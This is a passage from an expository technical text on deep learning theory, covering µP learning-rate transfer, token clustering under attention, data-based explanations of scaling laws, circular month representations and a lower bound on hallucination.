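With learning rates of 1, the output explodes. Learning rates of $1/n$ prevent this, but then the features hardly move, and the output changes only because 10,000 tiny changes to the $v_k$ push it in the same direction. Theorists call this regime lazy. A lazy network stays close to a linear function of its weights,

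$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

where $w_0$ is the initial weights, so training it is a form of linear regression. Theorists can solve that problem, and they can predict the average test error of such networks accurately. But because lazy networks don't learn features, the theory often predicts that a network needs more training examples than real ones do.

The last row of the table gives the other limit, in which the features change by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider. The output weights start much smaller, so the output begins near zero and the hidden values have to change more during training.

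The same contrast appears in networks of modest size. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

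In 2021, Yang and Hu classified the ways to scale initial weights and learning rates with width in networks of any depth. If a scaling neither makes training blow up nor leaves the network's output unchanged as width grows, the network's features either stay frozen during training or are learned. They gave the name maximal update parametrisation, or µP, to the scaling that lets every layer change as much as possible without blowing up.

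### Copying the learning rate from a small model

µP became popular because it seems to save engineers from tuning large models. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training, and finding a good value takes many training runs.

A simpler problem illustrates the idea. Suppose we add up $n$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply the sum by $c$, and get the best results when the product has a standard deviation of 2. The best $c$ is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. If we write $c = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$, the best $\alpha$ is 2 in both cases, so we can find it with 100 numbers and reuse it with 10,000. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that µP does the same for a network's hyperparameters.

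In a transformer trained with Adam, µP makes the learning rate of the hidden matrices proportional to 1/width. It makes the initial variance of the output matrix proportional to 1/width² instead of 1/width. It also divides attention scores by $d_{\mathrm{key}}$ instead of $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}$. The square root suits random queries and keys, but once training has aligned a query with the keys it should match, their dot products can grow in proportion to $d_{\mathrm{key}}$.

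Yang, Hu and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers. With standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192, and the widest network performed very badly at the best rate for the narrowest. Under µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text behaved the same way, and under µP the wider ones always did better.

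They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker evidence for µP than the learning-rate curves, since the GPT-3 model may have had poor settings. But the wide transformers with standard scaling also did worse than those with µP, even after Yang, Hu and colleagues had tuned their learning rates.

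The theory justifies transferring settings between models of different widths. For transfer between different depths, batch sizes and training times, Yang, Hu and colleagues had only experiments with transformers. They exclude settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, because these don't transfer.

### Why the limit doesn't fully explain the transfer

A stable limit makes transfer plausible but doesn't prove it. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved it for deep networks without nonlinearities, trained by plain gradient descent with the input and output layers fixed. After one step, the output of such a network is a polynomial in the learning rate,

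$$f = f_0 + \phi_1 \eta + \phi_2 \eta^2 + \dots + \phi_L \eta^L$$

where $L$ is the number of trained layers. Under µP, $f_0$ goes to zero as the width $n$ grows, and $\phi_k$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so only the linear term survives. For a single training example with target $y$ and an input whose entries have an average square of 1, $\phi_1$ approaches $Ly$. The best learning rate is then $1/L$, or 0.25 for four layers, at every large width. Hayou also proved that the best rate converges for any fixed number of steps. Under standard scaling it goes to zero, so there is no useful value to copy.

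At any finite width, the best learning rate still differs from its infinite-width limit. Hayou's result for one training step bounds the difference at order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the width $n$ only halves the bound. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the transfer is fast enough to be useful.

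Simon and colleagues concede that the theory "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". It lets the width go to infinity with the amount of data fixed, whereas real models have widths of a few thousand and train on trillions of tokens. The existence of a limit doesn't determine how quickly the best settings stabilise as width grows, which is what matters in practice.

One possible explanation is curvature. On the loss $h w^2/2$, a gradient step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$, so training diverges if $\eta$ is greater than $2/h$. In a network, the largest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness, plays the role of $h$. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Noci and colleagues found in 2024 that µP keeps the sharpness consistent across widths. The same learning rates should then be stable in small and large models. This leaves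 open why the sharpness settles so early, which nobody has derived for realistic networks.

Long training runs are a further difficulty. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports Yaida's finding that under µP the leading terms in a network's updates don't depend on the width, but the smaller corrections can accumulate over many steps. This fits recent findings, cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), that the transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs require adjustments to the weight decay.

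Yang, Hu and colleagues also argued that µP should be the only scaling that allows transfer across width, but this now looks doubtful. µP assumes that updates line up with the vectors they multiply, as the terms $u_k^2$ do in the example. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large evaluation from 2024 that cast doubt on this assumption and led to a different scaling, which does at least as well in practice. The 2026 paper also found no transfer in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors at unit length, until its scaling rules were changed. The prediction that some scaling allows transfer has held up well, but the exact rule depends on the architecture and on how training goes.

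### Two ways to take infinite depth

As a network gets deeper, its residual stream grows without bound unless each layer's contribution shrinks. Suppose 100 layers each add a number of size 1. If the signs are random, the sum has a typical size of 10, so dividing each contribution by $\sqrt{100}$ keeps it at 1. If all the layers push in the same direction, the sum is 100, and keeping it at 1 requires dividing each contribution by 100.

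Simon and colleagues, summarising work from 2023 to 2026, report that dividing each layer's output by the depth makes the stream change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it change randomly, like the position of a diffusing particle. Dey and colleagues (2025) found that transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions. Nobody knows yet which limit matters more, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the learning rate transfers across depth.

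These limits concern the training of deep networks. Separate work takes the weights as given and studies what many layers do to the tokens.

### Why repeated attention merges tokens

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and repeated averaging removes differences between tokens. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0 and 1, and at every layer each puts 70% of its attention on itself and 30% on the other. If the output replaces the old vectors, they become 0.3 and 0.7 after one layer. Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.4, so after ten layers it is about 0.0001. Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention without skip connections (the additions to the residual stream) or MLPs makes all tokens converge to the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose columns are all the same has rank one.

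With a skip connection, the tokens in this example still merge relative to their average, but more slowly. They become 0.3 and 1.7, so the gap grows to 1.4, but their average doubles from 0.5 to 1. Relative to the average, the gap shrinks by 30% at each layer, so after ten layers the ratio of gap to average is less than 3% of its original value.

Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes a model in which mathematicians can follow this process exactly. It treats tokens as particles that attract each other. To get it from a transformer, one drops the MLPs and the mask, keeps one attention head, and sets its query, key and value matrices to the identity in every layer. One also treats the layer number as a continuous time $t$ and represents normalisation by keeping every token $x_i$ on a sphere of radius 1. The tokens then move according to

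$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\!\left( \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}} \right), \qquad P_i(y) = y - (x_i \cdot y)\, x_i$$

The fraction is the usual softmax average, and $P_i$ removes the part of it that would push the token off the sphere. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. If $\beta$ is zero and the sphere is a circle, this is the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how oscillators synchronise.

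In three or more dimensions, for every $\beta \ge 0$ and almost every starting position, all tokens end up at a single point. The proof uses an energy,

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2} \sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$$

which never decreases as the tokens move. Because this function is real-analytic, like the functions in the proof that different prompts give different vectors, the tokens must settle into a stationary arrangement. In every such arrangement except the single cluster, there is some direction in which a small push makes the tokens leave. Two tokens at opposite poles are an example: they exert no sideways pull on each other, but the slightest displacement brings them together. The starting positions that lead to an arrangement of this kind have zero volume.

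### The equal-angle case

The theorem doesn't specify how long the merging takes. Rigollet derives exact rates for a symmetric case in which every pair of tokens has the same inner product $r$. This case is a good approximation for random vectors in many dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular, so $r$ starts close to 0.

The calculation is simplest in the unnormalised model, which replaces the softmax denominator by $n$. Token $i$ then moves at the velocity

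$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{n} \sum_{k \ne i} (x_k - r x_i)$$

To find how fast it approaches another token $j$, take the inner product with $x_j$. The term $k = j$ gives $1 - r^2$, and each of the other $n - 2$ terms gives $r - r^2$. Their sum is $(1-r)(1 + (n-1)r)$. Token $j$ moves towards token $i$ at the same rate, which doubles the result:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{2}{n}\, e^{\beta r} (1-r)\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

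The right-hand side is positive until $r$ reaches 1, so the tokens always approach each other. For $\beta = 0$ and a start at $r = 0$, the solution is

$$r(t) = \frac{e^{2t} - 1}{e^{2t} + n - 1}$$

With 1,000 tokens, $r$ is 0.006 at time 1, 0.29 at time 3 and 0.96 at time 5. At first the tokens point in all directions, so each is pulled only weakly towards the average and hardly moves.

When $\beta$ is positive, the final merging is too fast in the unnormalised model. The gap $1 - r$ eventually shrinks like $e^{-2e^{\beta}t}$ in that model, but like $e^{-2t}$ with the softmax denominator, whatever $\beta$ is. At $\beta = 5$, the decay rates are about 297 and 2.

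### Long-lived clusters

When $\beta$ is large, the tokens first gather into several tight groups, which stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. Then the closest two groups merge, then the next two, and so on until only one group remains. Physicists call such long-lived but temporary states metastable.

The equal-angle formula gives an idea of the times involved. Two groups of equal size behave like two tokens, and with the softmax they approach each other at the rate

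$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{2(1-r^2)}{1 + e^{\beta(1-r)}}$$

The exponential in the denominator is there because each token gives nearly all its attention to its own group. Integrating from $r = 0$ to $r = 0.99$ gives these merging times:

| $\beta$ | Time for two perpendicular groups to merge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 10 | about 1,100 |
| 20 | about 12 million |

If a layer's output is about as long as the residual stream, one unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer. If the output is a tenth as long, one unit corresponds to about ten layers. A network with 100 layers could therefore merge the groups at $\beta = 5$ but not at $\beta = 10$. The theorem about a single cluster describes the limit of infinite time, and for a sharp attention head, no network anyone could build would have enough layers for it to apply.

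This is fortunate, because a network that had merged all its tokens would give the same prediction at every position. Rigollet argues that states with several clusters let a transformer represent much more. The number of clusters is known only in special cases. For tokens that start out evenly spread, it grows roughly like $\sqrt{\beta}$.

A related analysis covers long prompts, where the number of tokens $n$ is large. If $\beta$ is fixed, attention spreads more evenly as $n$ grows, and averaging over nearly all the tokens makes them merge faster. Several recent models therefore multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with $\log n$, which corresponds to setting $\beta = \gamma \log n$ in the particle model.

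Suppose all inner products are $r = 0.5$ and $n = 10{,}000$. A token's unnormalised weight for itself is $n^{\gamma}$, and its total weight for the others is about $n^{1 + \gamma/2}$. The outcome depends on which of these is larger:

- For $\gamma = 1$, the two numbers are $10^4$ and $10^6$. Each token gives itself about 1% of its attention, so every output is almost the same average.
- For $\gamma = 2$, both are $10^8$. Each output is half the token itself and half the average, and two outputs have an inner product of 0.8 after normalisation.
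- For $\gamma = 3$, they are $10^{12}$ and $10^{10}$. Each token gives itself 99% of its attention, so the layer does almost nothing.

In general the change happens at $\gamma = 1/(1-r)$, and it becomes sharp as $n$ goes to infinity. Below this value the output directions all coincide, and above it their inner product stays at $r$. The result supports scaling scores by $\log n$, but engineers can't use it to choose the factor, because some pairs of tokens in a real prompt are much more alike than others and there is no single $r$ from which to compute the threshold.

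### Comparison with trained models

The main evidence that tokens cluster in real transformers comes from ALBERT XLarge, a language model that reads text in both directions. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the inner products between the model's tokens at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. The inner products move steadily towards 1, as the particle model predicts.

ALBERT is an unusually favourable case, though, because it uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes, and most language models don't. Inner products can also rise for reasons unrelated to attraction. For example, an MLP's bias adds the same vector at every position. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 each have the same vector of length 3 added to them, and it is perpendicular to both, their normalised inner product rises from 0 to 0.9, although the difference between them is unchanged. A better test would be to predict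 from the model's weights which tokens end up together, and how fast.

### What survives with more realistic assumptions

Tokens tend to merge wherever the normalisation is placed. The sphere model normalises after attention, but GPT and Llama normalise the input to attention and let the residual stream grow. A longer vector turns less when a layer adds something to it, so the merging slows down. In the equal-angle case, the stream's length eventually grows in proportion to $t$, which changes the equation for the gap from $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon$ to $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon/t$. The gap then shrinks like $1/t^2$ instead of $e^{-2t}$. Between time 10 and time 20 it shrinks by a factor of 4, compared with almost 500 million in the sphere model.

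The choice of weights matters much more. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, allowed any invertible query, key and value matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, still shared by all layers, and let $\beta$ grow with the number of tokens. They found three phases:

1. In a time that doesn't depend on $\beta$, the tokens flatten onto the subspace that belongs to the leading eigenvalue of $VK^\top Q$. They do so almost independently of one another, much as repeated multiplication by a matrix turns any vector towards its leading eigenvector.
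2. Over a time proportional to $\beta$, the tokens spread within that subspace as heat does, or do the reverse and concentrate into clusters. The signs of the weights determine which.
3. Over a time exponential in $\beta$, any clusters merge in pairs.

Bruno and colleagues proved the flattening for general weights, but they proved the later phases only under stronger conditions. Clusters are one possible outcome, but if $V$ is a rotation and $K^\top Q$ is the identity, the tokens can instead circle the sphere forever.

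Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, did not confine tokens to the sphere and looked for conditions on the weights under which tokens shrink to zero or grow without limit. In the two-token example, the skip connection gave 0.3 and 1.7, and the numbers keep growing. If the value matrix reverses the sign, the head subtracts the average, and the tokens become −0.3 and 0.3 and then shrink towards zero. Pham and colleagues proved that tokens shrink to zero when the query-key matrix is positive definite and another matrix, built from it and the value matrix, is negative definite. In all other cases, their simulations with random weights showed that tokens usually grew and formed a few groups that moved in the same direction.

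Ordinary models are unlikely to meet these definiteness conditions. A generic query-key matrix is neither positive nor negative definite, because of the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues that O'Desky proved. The simulations suggest that tokens should grow in this case, and they did in GPT-2 without its MLPs and normalisation. Pham and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with matrices constrained to fit their theory. Even with MLPs and normalisation, its tokens formed groups with similar directions in the later layers. This is some evidence that grouping still occurs in a complete network, but only in one constrained to fit the theory.

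The tendency of tokens to group is more robust than their collapse into a single final cluster. *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) adds position to the particle model. In the version based on rotary encodings, the energy is greatest when every token at position $s$ sits at $R_{-\omega s}\,u$, a fixed vector $u$ rotated by the angle $-\omega s$. Tokens at the same position still coincide, but different positions spread out along a circle. Fixed tokens at the start of the prompt can have a similar effect. The theorem identifies the arrangement with the most energy but does not prove that the tokens reach it. In this model the rotation also acts on what a token copies, whereas the usual rotary encoding changes only the attention scores. The paper also mentions earlier work in which masking together with layer normalisation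 can prevent simple rank collapse.

The identity weights also make attraction mutual, which is hard to reconcile with language. In the unnormalised model, token $i$ pulls on token $j$ as strongly as $j$ pulls on $i$, and the energy argument relies on this symmetry. Latifi Jebelli (2026), in *On Transformer Dynamics*, argues that a model of language needs forces that act in one direction only. For example, in an induction head, the second "A" in "A B C A" attends to "B", which can't attend back.

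All these theorems leave out the MLPs, which hold most of a layer's weights. An MLP could not separate identical tokens, but it could greatly enlarge the difference between tokens that differ slightly. Bruno and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how strong the MLPs are relative to attention, but they leave the question open.

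## Theorems about language data rather than the architecture

Most theorems so far are about the network, and they either allow any text or replace the text with random vectors. But a transformer trained on first names produces names, and the same transformer trained on court rulings would produce something like court rulings, so much of what a model does must come from its data. Explaining language models may therefore require a mathematical theory of text, which Tao placed between pure randomness and rigid pattern. Simon and colleagues suggest that people who study trained networks "may ultimately be studying the structure of data".

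### Similar results from different networks

If the data matter more than the architecture, different architectures should behave similarly after training on the same data, and image models often do. Simon and colleagues report that transformers and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, perform about equally well given the same data, computing power and training recipe. Image generators of the two types also turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

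*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measures how the loss on a token falls as the model sees more of the tokens before it. Transformers of different designs, a network without attention (Mamba) and a model that looks up matching passages all approached the same curve.

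Models with the same average loss can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data, as recurrent networks and transformers do on long parity strings.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder hypothesis, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge, even between vision models and language models. To test this, researchers show pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then compare the two sets of vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

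One popular measure, linear CKA, compares all the inner products between samples in one model with those in the other. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random Gaussian vectors of width $d$, it comes to about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 samples, this is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096, so wider models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. The effect is weaker in real models, whose vectors vary mostly along a few directions. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance.

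Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases by repeating the whole analysis with the captions shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures. They counted a score only to the extent that it exceeded what shuffled captions usually gave. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure is the share of a sample's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. By chance this share is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85.

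Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which samples are close neighbours, but not on distances or on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about overall arrangement. The paper connects all the samples in each model by the shortest possible network of links, and finds that more capable models increasingly share the same links. The agreement is weaker when the links must also have similar lengths. So models seem to converge on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less on how far apart they are. This evidence comes from comparing language models with models of images and video, and it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of similar training methods.

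### A scaling law from the frequencies of skills

The loss itself behaves in a similar way across many models. Within one family, it roughly follows

$$L(N) \approx L_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha_N}, \qquad L(D) \approx L_\infty + B\,D^{-\alpha_D}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large they get. Each formula applies when the other resource is plentiful. Simon and colleagues ask what determines the exponents and answer, "We still do not know." There are several candidate explanations, and most of them start from the data.

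Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a large number of separate skills and facts, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also assume that each token depends on one skill, and that the $k$-th most common skill is the relevant one with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Let the loss on a token be $b$ if the model lacks the skill and $a$ if it has it. A model that has learned the $n$ most common skills then has an average loss of

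$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common skills leave 5.8% of tokens uncovered, and the hundred most common leave 0.6%.

Two further assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to $N$, so $\alpha_N = \alpha$. If a model needs $\tau$ examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it learns satisfies $D p_n = \tau$. Then $n$ grows like $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

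Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 500 tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. They set the task frequencies so that $\alpha = 0.4$, for which the theory predicts exponents of 0.4 for size and 0.29 for data. Small networks roughly followed both laws. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, at different scales, while the average loss fell smoothly, so the average loss can be predictable even when individual skills are not.

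The results are messier for language. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most tokens depend on more than one skill, whereas the simple derivation assumes that each depends on only one. Michaud and colleagues also sorted tokens into groups that seem to need the same skill, and found tentative evidence that the frequencies of the groups match the measured exponent.

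The power law in the frequencies is an assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives it from a model of the data, but in that model a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel. Accounts of this kind also suggest that scaling stops where the power law in the data ends, and in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney and colleagues, 2022) the loss levels off there.

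### A scaling law from correlations in text

Nobody can list the skills that text requires. Cagnetta and colleagues instead predict the exponent from two statistics of the text. The first is the strength of the correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart, which they found falls roughly like $n^{-\beta}$. The second is $H_n$, the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal reader who has seen the $n$ tokens before it. The gap between $H_n$ and its limit shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$.

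Nested structure in language could explain such power laws. Suppose words pair up into phrases, phrases into clauses, and so on. The smallest unit containing two words $n$ positions apart is then typically about $\log_2 n$ levels up. If each level halves the correlation, words 16 positions apart have a correlation of $1/16$, and in general the correlation falls like $1/n$. If instead each word depended only on the one before it, and each step halved the correlation, words 16 positions apart would have a correlation of $1/65{,}536$.

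The scaling law follows in three steps.

1. Estimates from $D$ training tokens contain random noise of order $D^{-1/2}$. A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds this noise, so a model can use tokens up to a distance $n^*$ where $(n^*)^{-\beta} \approx D^{-1/2}$, or $n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
2. If the model makes good use of all tokens within that distance, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$.
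3. Substituting $n^*$ into the power law for $H_n$ gives

$$L(D) - H_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Training on ten times as much text should let a model use context 3.7 times as long and reduce the excess loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

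They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on varying amounts of each text, and the slopes agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. In a more detailed test, the losses at different distances $n$ followed different curves as the amount of data $D$ grew, but dividing $D$ by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^{\gamma}$ brought them close to a single curve, as the theory predicts.

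No parameter in the formula is fitted to the scaling curve, but the prediction doesn't come from raw text alone. There are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of their best-trained models. The second step also depends on the architecture, and they expect it to fail for shallow networks. With their data, the models could use only the previous few tens of tokens. It is unknown whether the law holds for trillions of training tokens and context windows of 100,000 tokens.

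### A scaling law from crowded vectors

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation that depends much less on the data. A model with a width of a few thousand must represent over 50,000 tokens and many more concepts, so it can't give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. If it represents them all anyway, their vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition.

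Liu and colleagues studied this in a toy network trained to compress a long list of features into $m$ numbers and then restore the list. If the network represents only the $m$ most common features, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. The loss then follows a power law only if the frequencies do, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

If the network represents all the features, the loss comes from interference between them, which for any two features is proportional to the squared dot product of their vectors. For random unit vectors this averages $1/m$, because the squares of a unit vector's $m$ coordinates sum to one. The loss should therefore be inversely proportional to the width $m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, and it was in the toy network. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models also fit this prediction.

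The three explanations differ in what they need as input:

| Explanation | Input | Predicted exponent | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills (Michaud and colleagues) | How fast skill frequencies fall ($\alpha$) | $\alpha$ for size, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for data | Tentative estimates of skill frequencies |
| Longer useful context (Cagnetta and colleagues) | $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | $\gamma/(2\beta)$ for data | Small models on two datasets |
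| Crowded vectors (Liu and colleagues) | Strong superposition | 1 for width | Four families of open models |

They could all be partly right, since they concern different limits on a model. But measured exponents are a weaker test than they seem, because an exponent depends on the choice of $L_\infty$, whose true value for English is unknown. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of weights grows like the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width means an exponent of about 1/3 for size. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the mean loss of the Pythia models, but the choice of $L_\infty$ could account for the difference. If $L_\infty$ is 2 and a model with eight times as many weights lowers the loss from 3 to 2.5, the excess over $L_\infty$ halves, which gives an exponent of 1/3. A power law fitted to the total loss gives 0.088.

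Direct evidence also suggests that not every scaling law comes from a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues report that Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, observed power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs.

### Why the months form a circle

Text statistics can also predict the shape of a model's internal representations. Several groups have found that language models represent the months as points on a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

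Their proof concerns word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector. These models learn from the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance. Training approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of $M$. A word's coordinates are its entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the size of the eigenvalue.

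In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. Each row of the months' co-occurrence matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves.

The four seasons make a small example. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

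$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.4. Used as coordinates, they put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), four points in order around a circle. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.2, so it adds a small alternating variation. The remaining eigenvector has the same value for every season, so it doesn't separate them.

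With twelve months there are more waves. If the entries decay exponentially with distance, over a range $\sigma$, the amplitude of the $n$-th wave for many evenly spaced words is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

The slowest waves are the largest, so the two leading directions show a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them.

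Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from word counts in Wikipedia, not from the representations they wanted to predict. They compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and with the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The shapes agreed well, although the predicted overall size was usually wrong. In the word embeddings, the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars. The kinks fit the explanation, because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about the wars, which breaks the symmetry there.

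When Karkada and colleagues erased all the information about how often months appear with each other, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in order around a circle. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries of the matrix. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

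For transformers, the match in shape supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A transformer's vectors depend on context, which the theory leaves out. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings for months because it is also a verb, but Gemma can use the prompt to identify it as a month. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so it gives similar vectors to 1735 and 1835, which the theory doesn't predict. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics only for word embeddings. Training a transformer on altered text and checking whether its representations change as predicted would provide stronger evidence.

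### A lower bound on false statements

The data also limit how accurate a model's answers can be, whatever its architecture. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates (produces false statements), even under ideal training conditions, if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived such bounds by reducing the problem of generating statements to that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

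Birthdays illustrate the reduction. Ignoring leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose each person comes up in questions as often as in the training text, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model answers with a wrong date.

We can turn the model into a judge by accepting any date to which it gives a probability above 1/364 and rejecting the rest. We test the judge on true dates half the time and random wrong dates the other half, and call its error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$.

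1. Every wrong date that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/364. The share of wrong dates it accepts is therefore at most the probability that the model gives to those dates.
2. If the model is calibrated, the share of true dates that the judge rejects equals the total probability that the model gives to rejected dates. At most 1/364 of this belongs to the true date, and the rest belongs to wrong dates.
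3. The two shares add up to $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$, and the probabilities of all the wrong dates add up to $\mathrm{err}$. So

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{364} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in step 2.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these statements, or 20%, are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we hid one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the text didn't give that birthday. A new question is like the hidden statement, so about 20% of new questions are about people whose birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

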